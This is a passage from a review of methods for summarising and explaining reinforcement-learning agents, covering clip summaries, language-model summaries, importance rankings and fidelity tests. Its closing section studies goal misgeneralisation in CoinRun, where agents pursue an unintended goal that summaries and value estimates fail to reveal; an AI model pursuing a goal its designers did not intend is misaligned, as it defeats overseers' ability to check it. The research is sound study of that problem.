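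The order of examples may also matter, though neither model of the viewer accounts for it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes research that borrows from classroom teaching by showing easy demonstrations before harder ones. This order keeps learners from being overwhelmed when several features affect what a robot does.

### Showing where two agents differ

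Someone choosing between two agents needs to see how they differ. Separate summaries can easily show only what the agents have in common, because good agents tend to have the same important states and act the same way in them. For example, HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the original robot and the faulty copy that goes straight at D might both show B and C, where the two robots behave identically.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) proposes the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, which compares two agents by finding states in which they choose different actions. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other would do. If their actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps while the algorithm records what happens. The algorithm then restores the game to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because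 the leader determines which states come up.

For the two robots, this would find only D, as long as a run reaches it. With ten runs for each leader, the number Amitai and Amir used, the chance that at least one run reaches D is about 88%.

More complicated agents may disagree thousands of times, often without consequence. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, they may soon be in the same position again. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by where the agents end up after $h$ steps:

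$$\text{importance} = \big|\,V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\,\big|$$

Here $s^{L}_{+h}$ is the state the leader reaches and $s^{D}_{+h}$ is the state the other agent reaches. The value $V$ of a state is the sum of the two agents' estimates, after rescaling each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. The summary shows the five highest-ranked disagreements, with limits on how much the clips may overlap.

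Adding the estimates works well when both agents give the same state a lower value. But if each agent gives a value of 1 to the state it reached and 0 to the state the other reached, both sums are 1 and the importance is 0. The method can therefore miss cases in which the agents have different goals, which would matter to someone choosing between a cautious car and a fast one. Calculating the difference between the two states' values separately for each agent, then adding the absolute differences, would avoid this problem.

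Amitai and Amir first tested the summaries on Frogger, a game about guiding a frog across a road and a river. The three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Seventy-four people saw either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS summaries and were asked to choose the better agent in each pair. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs. The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled even on pairs that included the 110,000-point agent. Several people thought that agent looked indecisive, probably because of one clip in which it jumped back and forth between logs. A direct comparison makes such misunderstandings less likely because viewers can see what another agent would have done in the same place.

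The second study, with 45 people, used simulated cars on a highway. One car had learned to drive fast with a clear lane ahead, another to keep its distance, and a third to drive fast in the right-hand lane. People had to identify which of two cars showed more of a given trait. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS for one of the two pairs. Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to chance, because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping car happened to show it in the right-hand lane. For one question about the other pair, people did somewhat but not significantly worse with DISAGREEMENTS. Its clips showed the clear-lane car with no car ahead, so it could drive faster than the car trained for speed.

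Disagreement summaries therefore seem better for deciding which agent is stronger than for learning what each is like. A car's habits are most visible in ordinary traffic, including situations where another car would do the same. People's confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary in either study.

### Summaries in words

Someone watching clips has to notice patterns themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find them instead. Hand-written rules first turn every observation and action into a short description, such as which objects are nearby and which way the agent moves. The language model receives the descriptions from 50 runs, along with the rewards and an explanation of the task, and writes a summary of the agent's behaviour.

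Because the language model's answers vary, SySLLM generates ten summaries and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the summary with the median distance from the average, since summaries close to the average tend to be vague and those far from it are more specific. This makes the result more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because a mistake that appears in all ten summaries will also appear in the chosen one.

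Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the method to runs too long for a single request by having the model summarise them in parts and then summarise the summaries. They tested it on eight agents from small grid worlds and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and compared the generated text with summaries by graduate students who had watched two minutes of video. On average, the text covered 84% of the students' points, and the students supported 84% of its claims, with partial matches counting half. The paper describes both scores as consistently above 80%, but coverage was below 80% for three agents and support was below 80% for two.

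About one claim in six therefore lacked support. For example, the summary of an agent that had to find its way past walls included the claim that "the agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all the experts rejected. Other statements are misleading but not plainly false. A Crafter agent that acted entirely at random was criticised in its summary for a "lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". The agent had no strategy to adapt, but a reader who didn't know this might think it was trying to survive and failing.

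A study with 192 people compared the text with clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. After watching two minutes of an agent opening locked doors, 75.5% preferred the text as a description of its behaviour. They also rated it higher on every measure of quality, including clarity and accuracy. In a second task, they had to match a summary to one of three videos. The text made no significant difference to accuracy for any of the three agents, and the odds ratios fell on both sides of 1, at 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39. But people were significantly more confident with the text for one agent.

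The 2025 abstract describes text as matching or surpassing clips at this task, but the results establish neither claim. A ratio of 0.58 could mean that 70% of one group answered correctly and 80% of the other, and a study of this size could easily miss such a difference. The preference is also hard to interpret because people had seen the agent at length before they rated the text, so they were judging how well it described something familiar, not how much they could learn from it.

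Some people liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. These explanations deserve the most caution, because the language model had no access to the policy and could only guess at reasons from the agent's behaviour, the rewards and the task description.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, show how such guesses can go wrong. They programmed agents for a simulated search-and-rescue mission, so they knew the true reason for every action. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. GPT-4 explained single actions that fitted either strategy. Given only samples of an exploring agent's states and actions, it identified the strategy in none of 20 cases, because it assumed the agent was trying to rescue people. For agents that did put rescue first, the same assumption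 helped it identify the strategy in 60% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by training a decision tree to copy the agent and giving GPT-4 the rules that led to each action. Accuracy for the exploring agents rose to 90%. The rules showed, for example, that the agent had checked for unexplored rooms but not for rubble. Newer language models may draw better conclusions from samples alone, but no model can recover a distinction that the samples don't contain.

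In a study with 29 people, participants predicted the agent's next action more accurately with the rule-based explanations than with no explanation (odds ratio 4.0) or with sample-based explanations (odds ratio 14.2). These figures suggest that the sample-based explanations were worse than none. Yet participants rated the two kinds as about equally helpful and could not reliably spot false statements in them. Some noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might have fitted another agent.

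In another study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how teams of agents coordinate their tasks. They answered better with the paper's summaries than with simpler ones, but rated them higher only for completeness. These studies give good reason to measure what people can do with a summary rather than rely on which one they prefer.

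### Checking the words against the policy

Researchers can also test a textual explanation without asking people for their opinions. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn explanations into rules and check whether the rules choose the same actions as the agent. Their method sorts each measurement into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states in which the agent took the same action, and keeps the most frequent conditions. A fixed template then produces sentences such as "I do this action when speed is low and angle is high". A language model is used only to translate the user's question into a database search. Terra and colleagues also tried having three language models write the sentences, but the models left out information and misdescribed the data.

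Terra and colleagues tested the rules on three standard control games and a simulation of mobile phone antennas. When they used two levels per measurement and otherwise kept their preferred settings, the rules matched about 75% of the agents' actions. With five levels, the rules matched 80%, but the average explanation grew from about 15 conditions to 20, which is a lot to remember. These figures may be slightly optimistic because they measured agreement on the same recorded steps they had used to build the rules.

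They also used the rules to play the games. In MountainCar, rules that matched 92% of the actions sometimes got the car up the hill. In CartPole, the rules in one set of tests matched 73% of the actions on average but earned only about 17% of the highest reward recorded for the game. One would expect this if a few decisions determine the outcome, because a percentage of matching actions counts every decision equally. A description of the robot as going "straight, straight, right" would be correct for 30 of the 31 decisions it makes in ten typical runs, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what happens at the blocked door. A better score for a description would weight each decision by its importance.

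Other researchers use prediction to train or test the language model. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to explain agents' decisions. Both people and language models predicted those decisions more accurately from its explanations than from those of models trained in more standard ways. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether statements about how agents change during training are informative by checking whether they help someone tell early behaviour from late behaviour. Because a language model's verdict on another model's text may be circular, the paper uses judges from three model families and checks some of the statements with people.

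Admoni and colleagues suggest illustrating each written claim in a summary with clips. A reader could then see that the agent near the walls was only walking past them. But clips chosen to illustrate a claim will tend to confirm it, so it would be safer to include some where the claim should hold but doesn't.

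## How rankings and summaries are tested

Pouget and colleagues consider an exact ranking by true importance infeasible for all but very simple policies, because decisions interact, outcomes involve chance and there are too many states. Researchers therefore test a ranking indirectly, by its effect on the agent's performance. If the ranking is good, the agent should do well when it keeps only the top-ranked decisions and badly when it loses them.

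*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly remove the critical steps and measure how far the agent's performance drops. The survey calls removing the non-critical steps a "dual form" of this test, but the two can disagree, because the first tests whether the agent needs the critical steps and the second tests whether those steps are enough. For example, the robot passes two cupboards, X and Y, with a key in each. If either key opens the door, the robot always succeeds when it keeps only its decision at X, which suggests that X is important. But it also succeeds when it loses only that decision, which suggests that X isn't important. If the door needs both keys, the robot fails in both cases, so removing the decision suggests that X is important and keeping only that decision suggests that it isn't.

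### Keeping only the top decisions

Pruning, the test that Pouget and colleagues introduced, supports only the claim that the kept decisions, combined with the chosen default, earn a certain share of the return.

The test partly repeats the procedure that produced the ranking. Pouget and colleagues rank states by swapping in a default action, then test the ranking by swapping in the same one. McNamee and Chockler use random actions both times. Reusing the default makes sense for someone building a simpler controller around it, but it is less fair for comparing methods, because a ranking by the value gap doesn't take the default into account. For the robot with four decisions, B ranks as highly as C and D by the value gap. If the default is to repeat the previous action, the robot goes straight at B anyway, so keeping the policy's action there makes no difference. If the default is to turn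 left, keeping that action is essential. Testing a ranking with a different default from the one used to build it would show how much of its success carries over.

Pouget and colleagues also tried random actions as the default, and reported that the choice of default did not affect their conclusions. That holds for their main comparison, since their ranking still needed fewer states than a random one, but not for how much one can prune, which changed a great deal in several games. They also changed the default in the ranking and the test together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ranking made with one default works with the other.

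Pruning favours decisions that come up often, so a ranking can pass this test and still leave out a vital decision. Suppose the robot keeps only its decision at C and otherwise repeats its previous action. It then fails only when it meets the blocked door, so it earns 0.9, which just meets Pouget and colleagues' stricter target of 90%. A ranking that put D last would therefore pass. The Ochiai formula, which puts D first and C second, would do badly on this test because a robot that keeps only D never gets past C.

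This preference also explains why ranking states by how often the agent visits them can look so good. Suppose a policy has 1,000 states, and the agent spends 90% of its steps in 100 of them. If the pruned policy keeps those 100, it still makes about 90% of the original decisions, so it will probably do well. The ranking has discarded 90% of the states but only 10% of the steps, and it does not show which decisions matter. The robot earns 0.9 whether it keeps A, B and C or C alone, but the policy chooses 97% of the actions in the first case and 32% in the second. McNamee and Chockler point out that a ranking can instead favour states that are important but rare. The pruned policy may then keep many states and still act at random most of the time.

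Pouget and colleagues ran one check that uses no default action in the test itself. They compared a CartPole policy that earned the full 200 points with one that earned 97 because they had stopped its training early. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in 80% of the tenth ranked most important for the good policy. They disagreed a great deal in the tenth of states that came up most often. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a policy learns the right actions in the most important states first. The higher agreement in the top-ranked states is encouraging, because two policies should agree where one action is clearly better. However, the evidence comes from one pair of policies, and even unrelated policies would agree about half the time in a game with only two actions.

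### Acting at random through a critical stretch

Changing a few actions in a recording would not be a realistic test, because the later states would have been different too. Guo and colleagues therefore designed a fidelity test that plays the game again:

1. Take the $K$ steps that the explanation ranks highest, and find the longest unbroken run of steps among them. Call its length $l$.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that stretch.
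3. Take random actions for $l$ steps.
4. Let the agent finish the game with its own policy.
5. Compare the final reward with the recorded one, and call the difference $d$.

If the game lasted $T$ steps and the reward could change by at most $d_{\max}$, the score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

A low score is good, because it means that a short stretch had a large effect. But the score depends only on the ratio of the two shares. If a stretch covers 10% of the game and changes the reward by 50% of the maximum, the ratio is 0.2 and the score is −1.61. A stretch that covers 2% of the game and changes the reward by 10% of the maximum gets the same score, even though the first stretch is much more useful to someone trying to find out why the agent won.

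The test also ignores isolated steps. Suppose the top ten steps in a 100-step game are 12, 30, 31, 32, 47, 55, 63, 71, 77 and 90. The test randomises only steps 30 to 32. If the result depended entirely on step 77, the explanation would have included the right step, but the test would show no effect. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a better test might use several sequences.

Because the length of the stretch varies, a scattered ranking can still do well. If the steps of a 200-step game were ranked at random, the top 10% would be 20 scattered steps, and the longest unbroken run would typically be two steps, or 1% of the game. If random actions there changed the reward by 5% of the maximum, the ratio would again be 0.2. Length also limits how well a long stretch can do, since one covering 10% of the game can't get a ratio below 0.1, even if it decides the result every time.

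Chance can produce good scores too. If an agent wins 60% of its games whatever it does in the chosen stretch, and the rest of the game is random, a replay will end differently from the recorded game 48% of the time. The formula uses the absolute difference, so wins that become losses don't cancel losses that become wins, and a meaningless stretch covering 1% of the game would get an excellent score. One could rule this out by also replaying each game without any random actions and subtracting the change that occurs anyway.

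In a game where the only outcomes are winning and losing, a single replay often leaves the result unchanged. Then $d$ is 0 and its logarithm is undefined, so an implementation has to average over several replays first or add a small constant. *RICE* uses the average change in reward.

Later papers changed the test, so their scores are easy to misread. The supplement to *StateMask* reverses the sign so that high scores are good. *RICE* also uses the reversed formula but chooses the stretch differently.

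| Source | Stretch with random actions | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps | Log of length share minus log of reward share | Low |
| *StateMask* supplement | Longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps | Log of reward share minus log of length share | High |
| *RICE* | Window with the highest average importance | Log of reward share minus log of length share | High |

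The choice of stretch can matter as much as the sign. Suppose a ten-step game has importance scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The top five steps are 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9, so the longest unbroken run is steps 7 to 9. But the three-step window with the highest average is steps 2 to 4. The window seems the better choice, since it can include isolated peaks and gives every method a stretch of the same length. However, its results are not comparable with those from the longest run, even though the formula is the same. *StateMask* is unclear about which it uses. Its main text describes choosing the sequence that contains the most critical steps, which sounds more like a window.

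Guo and colleagues report that their method, EDGE, scored higher than several other ways of explaining a return predictor in Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. In *StateMask*, the mask beat EDGE and two value-based measures in all ten games, with $K$ set to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps. *RICE* reports scores similar to those of the original mask.

The mask has an advantage in this test because it learned from the effects of random actions, the same effects the test measures, while EDGE learned only from recordings. This doesn't invalidate the result, but it limits the conclusion to importance as measured by random actions.

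One of the competing methods was also weaker than the published methods it was based on. *StateMask* includes a "value-max" method, which it attributes to the HIGHLIGHTS paper by Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues. Both papers use differences between action values, but *StateMask*'s version scores a state by its value, $V(s)$, so it could not tell the robot's four decisions apart. *StateMask* also takes the absolute value of the competing methods' scores. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, this ranks states where the result is already certain as the most important and evenly balanced states as the least. The comparison with the lazy gap is more informative, because *StateMask* computed that measure from action values, as Jacq and colleagues defined it.

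### Forcing random actions in new games

The fidelity test replays games that the method has already explained. Guo and colleagues also tested whether explanations from their method, EDGE, apply to new games. They explained 2,000 games that the agent had won and listed the 30 time steps that were most often critical. They then played 500 new games in which the agent had to act at random at those steps. Its win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong, 43 in Kick-And-Defend and 35 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. With the best competing method in each game, it fell by 30, 41 and 34 points. The results for Kick-And-Defend and You-Shall-Not-Pass varied by several points between repetitions, so EDGE has a clear lead only in Pong.

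The 85-point fall that *StateMask* reported in Pong came from a similar test. It isn't directly comparable with the 65 points from the EDGE paper, because the two tests forced different numbers of random actions. *StateMask* also tested EDGE under its own conditions. In Pong the fall was 63 points, close to the EDGE paper's result, but in You-Shall-Not-Pass the win rate fell by only 3 points instead of 35, and in Kick-And-Defend by 10 instead of 43. These gaps might come from different agents or a different number of forced steps, but they are large enough that neither paper's figures should be used as a general measure of how good EDGE is.

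The number of randomised steps also strongly affects the results. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell in the tests in *StateMask*.

| Game and share of steps | EDGE | State value | Lazy gap | *StateMask* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong, 20% | 65.7 | 7.1 | 57.0 | 85.5 |
| Pong, 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
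| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 20% | 6.9 | 55.1 | 50.6 | 61.7 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| StarCraft II, 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| StarCraft II, 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

In Pong, ranking decisions by state value looks useless when 10% of actions are random, but better than ranking by the lazy gap when 30% are. In StarCraft II, all four methods cause the same fall in performance at 30%, presumably because the agent already loses every game. A test with few random actions distinguishes the methods better, and plotting results at several percentages is more informative than reporting any single one.

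Neither paper's table includes results for randomly chosen steps, so the size of these effects is hard to judge. When Liu and colleagues disturbed a Pong agent in 30 randomly chosen states, its win rate fell by 55 points. They used a different agent, but their result suggests that disruption alone could cause much of a 65-point fall. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their test for teams by including a comparison with randomly chosen agents.

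Even with such a comparison, a large drop in performance shows only that the agent's actions at these steps, taken together, were better than random ones. If an explanation marked A and C as the robot's critical decisions, acting at random at both would make the robot fail two times in three. All of these failures would come from C, but the explanation would get credit for A as well. Testing A and C separately would show that A didn't contribute to the failures.

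Measuring how much retraining improves the agent can also fail to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. When *StateMask* retrained a half-trained agent for the board game Breakthrough, the agent's win rate rose by 66 to 69 percentage points regardless of which of the four methods had chosen the steps.

### Asking people what they think and what they can do

*StateMask* also asked 41 people to compare the methods. They watched videos of Kick-And-Defend, the simulated penalty shootout, with each method's critical steps highlighted, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Of the participants, 71% chose *StateMask* for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. Guessing among the four methods would give 25%. The participants were a convenience sample, and 29% of them were experts in explaining reinforcement learning or had published on it.

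*StateMask* concludes that its method helps users understand an agent's policy better, but the study didn't measure understanding. Most people would expect the kick to be the critical moment in a penalty shootout. An explanation that highlighted the kick in every video would match this intuition without depending on the agent. If an agent's success depended on something unexpected, such as where it stood long before the kick, a correct explanation might well get fewer votes.

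A study that gives people a task with a right answer avoids this problem. In the Pac-Man experiments by Amir and Amir, for example, people had to pick the better of two agents. Guo and colleagues report that, in their own study, EDGE was better than feature-level explanations at helping people identify good policies and investigate how an agent had played. Such results apply only to the task people performed, so someone who can pick the stronger agent may still be unable to find its mistakes.

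Pouget and colleagues did no user study and say that any strong claim about interpretability would need one. They cite research on programmers instead. Some of this research found that programmers don't go through a list of suspicious lines in order, which casts doubt on the value of a ranking. A larger and more recent study of professionals found substantial benefits even from mediocre fault-localisation tools. This evidence is indirect at best, because a programmer can read a suspicious line and see what is wrong with it, whereas a highly ranked game state shows only where the agent's choice mattered.

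### Whether the ranking comes out the same twice

If two runs of the same method on the same agent give different rankings, at least one of them is unreliable. *StateMask* and *RICE* both repeated their experiments three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They report how much the fidelity scores varied, but this doesn't show whether the same steps ranked highest each time. When either of two keys is enough, one mask could protect the decision at X and randomise the one at Y, and another could do the reverse. Both would leave the robot's return unchanged, even though they protect entirely different decisions. The overlap between the steps that the two masks mark is a more useful figure. If each marks 10% of the steps, chance alone would give an overlap of about a tenth of the marked steps.

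Rankings from sampled runs can be unstable for states the agent rarely visits. Suppose we rank the robot's decisions with the Ochiai formula, a mutation rate of 1/2 and repeated actions as the default. In each run, the robot has a 2.5% chance of reaching D and taking the default action there. If this happens in at least one run, D comes first, but with 40 runs there is a 36% chance that it never happens and D comes last. Two people using the same method could easily reach opposite conclusions about D. With 400 runs, D would almost always come first. Reporting how often the agent visited each state would warn readers about such cases.

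Researchers also test whether an explanation stays the same when something else changes slightly. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tests that disturb the agent's input or the parameters of its network. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which explains an agent's actions by masking parts of the image it sees, measures how fast an explanation $e$ changes near a state $s$:

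$$\max_{\lVert s' - s\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(s') - e(s)\rVert}{\lVert s' - s\rVert}$$

A low value means a stable explanation, but an explanation that gave every state the same importance would get a perfect 0. A correct ranking may also need to change abruptly between similar states. In Pong, moving the ball by a few pixels can put it out of the paddle's reach, and the agent's next action then no longer matters. It makes more sense to require rankings to be stable between random seeds than between neighbouring states.

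### Cases with a known answer

In a small enough environment, one can calculate the exact importance of each decision, as with the robot that makes four decisions, and compare a method's ranking with the results. This would also be easy in an environment like the 196-state grid world that Pranger and colleagues used.

An exact calculation can show how accurately a method estimates one kind of importance, but not which kind is right. For the robot, Ochiai ranks D above C. This is an error if importance means the loss measured from the start of the run. If it means the loss measured once the robot is in the state, C and D tie and neither order is wrong. Success in a small grid is also weak evidence that a method can handle the problems that large games add, such as states that never came up during the ranking.

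Board games can give exact answers in a harder setting. In one Connect 4 game that a half-trained agent lost, *StateMask* marked the agent's second-to-last move as the most critical. The agent had played in the seventh column, after which every possible last move lost. The second column would have kept a chance of winning. Connect 4 is solved, meaning that a computer can find the result of any position under perfect play, so one could check every marked move in hundreds of games instead of one. This would identify the moves that turned a won position into a drawn or lost one, though an imperfect opponent might not have exploited them.

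Another option is to plant a fault by forcing a good policy to take a bad action in one state, then check whether the ranking identifies it. This ranking must be compared with the original policy's. The value gap rates D highly either way, so it would seem to find a fault planted there even if it had detected no change. Planting a fault in each state in turn would expose this.

A method that found a forced wrong action might still miss natural faults, as with the planted errors in Who&When Pro. Forcing one wrong action leaves the rest of the policy intact, while a flaw in training may affect many similar states.

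### Benchmarks for explanation methods

A shared benchmark would at least ensure that everyone used the same agents and the same formula. *XRL-Bench* (2024) compares explanation methods on four fidelity metrics, which measure how much the agent's choices change when the important or unimportant parts of a state are masked or disturbed. Methods that use the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to each input, did much better than methods that disturb the input and measure the change in output. The benchmark's "state importance" scores rank the features within a state rather than the states themselves, so its results can't be used to choose a method for ranking decisions.

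*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark for verbal explanations. A language model reads an explanation of an agent and predicts what the agent will do in an unseen state. The explanation scores higher the more often the predictions are right. The agents play the survival game Crafter, and their training rewards gave them different habits: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters.

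The system that writes the explanations can use four tools, including HIGHLIGHTS, but it verifies claims with only two of them. The paper treats these two as inherently faithful because they check their output against the agent's actual decisions, and HIGHLIGHTS as useful but potentially noisy. One of the faithful tools edits a state and records what the agent does. This is a sensible way to verify a claim about what the agent would do, but it can't verify that a decision mattered, because that requires continuing the episode to see how the return changes.

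Predicted actions can always be checked against the agent's actual actions. But a language model with prior knowledge of Crafter may predict many actions correctly without any explanation, so its accuracy without one is the natural baseline. The agents may also act alike much of the time. If the diamond seeker and the item hoarder chose the same action in 80% of states, a perfect description of the wrong agent would still score 80%. Testing each explanation on the other agents too would show how much of its score reflects the agent it describes. One could also test only the states in which the agents act differently.

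## What the selected decisions leave out

A policy has an action for every state, but even an accurate ranking shows a viewer only a few decisions, so the viewer has to guess what the policy does in other states. The selection also depends on the outcome used to rank decisions and on the states that came up in the sampled runs.

### Behaviour between the examples

Suppose an agent has 100 states with four possible actions in each, and a summary shows ten state-action pairs. Only about one in a million deterministic policies match those pairs. But the agent could take any of four actions in each of the other 90 states, so $4^{90}$ policies (about $1.5 \times 10^{54}$) still fit the summary.

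Leaving out the other 90 states would be harmless if every action did equally well in all of them, as in state A of the four-decision robot example. But Pouget and colleagues' pruned policies needed about half of the ranked states in MiniGrid and a tenth in Breakout. Even a tenth of the states in an Atari game is probably far more than anyone would watch.

A viewer therefore has to assume something about how the agent generalises, for example that it acts the same way in similar states. If the 100 states fall into ten groups and the agent takes one action in each group, an example from every group leaves only one possible policy. If two of the ten examples come from the same group, one group has no example and four policies remain. However, the viewer has to group the states as the agent does, which some people in the study by Lage and colleagues failed to do.

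A viewer who assumes that the agent pursues a goal competently can narrow down the possible policies even faster. If 20 goals are plausible and each has a single best policy, at most 20 policies remain before the viewer has seen any examples. This only works if the agent's real goal is among the 20 and some of the examples come from states where the best action depends on the goal.

There is some evidence that agents have consistent goals in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. With 24 objects, there were 276 pairs to test. They gave each object a score and modelled the agent's choice as

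$$\Pr(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted, with 89.7% accuracy, which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The agents' training had not required such consistency. These results suggest that 24 scores can describe most of an agent's choices across 276 pairs, but Brown and Young used about 207 pairs to estimate the scores, and a viewer usually sees five or ten clips.

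Another remedy is to let viewers ask what the agent would do in other states. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* combines summaries with answers to users' questions. Asking questions only helps viewers who already suspect that the summary leaves something out.

### Small losses in ordinary states

The ordinary decisions can contain much of the difference between a good agent and a poor one. Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a poor CartPole policy, which chose different actions in about 36 of every 100 states. Only two of those 36 were in the top-ranked tenth. In a summary of five states drawn at random from that tenth, the two policies would look identical about a third of the time.

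Pouget and colleagues conclude that the policies differ mostly in lower-ranked states. Most of the differences are there, but counting them doesn't show which ones made the poor policy lose about half the return. The two differences near the top of the ranking might have reduced the return more than the other 34 together. To find out, one could give the good policy the poor one's actions only in the top tenth of states, then only in the rest, and compare the returns.

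Ordinary decisions could together matter more than the selected ones. An agent that loses 0.1 points at each of 200 routine steps loses 20 points in total, four times as much as it would lose from a single 5-point mistake. A ranking would still put the single mistake first because it scores each decision separately.

However, showing ordinary decisions doesn't necessarily help people judge an agent. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed people clips of Pac-Man agents and asked them to pick the better of two agents. People who saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids repetition, were right 70% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw randomly sampled, typical play. Typical play may contain little besides small losses, which are hard to notice in a video.

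Comparing agents can help, as in the DISAGREEMENTS summaries by Amitai and Amir. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) extends this idea to agents with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Two agents will almost never choose the same angle, so the method measures how far apart their choices are. But this requires a second agent, and ranking disagreements can still leave out many small ones. The simplest safeguard is to report the agent's average return alongside the clips, since five clips can't show it.

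### The same jumps for two different goals

A state-action pair records what the agent did but not why. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

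A summary of the training levels would probably show the agent jumping over monsters and pits, because a mistake there ends the run. An agent whose goal was the coin would make the same jumps. Even if the ranking of decisions were completely correct, the viewer would still not know which goal the agent was pursuing.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the levels on which this confusion is unavoidable. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde R$ the substitute goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. The level does not distinguish the goals if

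$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In some levels, every policy that is best for a substitute goal is also best for the intended one. Clips from these levels can't reveal that a skilled agent has the wrong goal, however well one chooses them.

Training may not correct the agent if few levels distinguish the substitute goal from the intended one. Suppose such levels make up 1% of training and returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may stop before it removes such a small loss. But even a few of these levels can help a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained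 with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins in any position.

Even clips from levels with a moved coin can mislead, because the agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. About two thirds of random sets of five clips would show the standard agent getting the coin at least three times. A better summary would use levels where the agent must turn aside to reach the coin.

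The agent's own value estimates don't reveal the problem either. CoinRun agents have a policy and a separate value network, called the critic, which estimates the return from each state. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to states near the end wall, and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot in front of the wall. The policy was therefore heading right rather than to the wall. A summary that used this critic to find important states would rank them by a goal that the designer didn't intend and the policy didn't follow.

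An agent's uncertainty is also a poor guide to which decisions matter. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. The agent rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the end wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random times worked better than asking when it was unsure.

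Trinh and colleagues then trained a helper to decide when the expert should take over. A helper given the game screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. They suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin. If so, an importance measure based on the policy's own confidence would probably miss the moment when the agent runs past the coin.

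More recent work suggests that a viewer would also need to know how the agent was trained. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents on one object and then on another. These agents often still valued features of the first object after the second stage, and reversing the order of training could change what they pursued. Two agents could therefore behave alike on their latest task and still behave differently in other situations.

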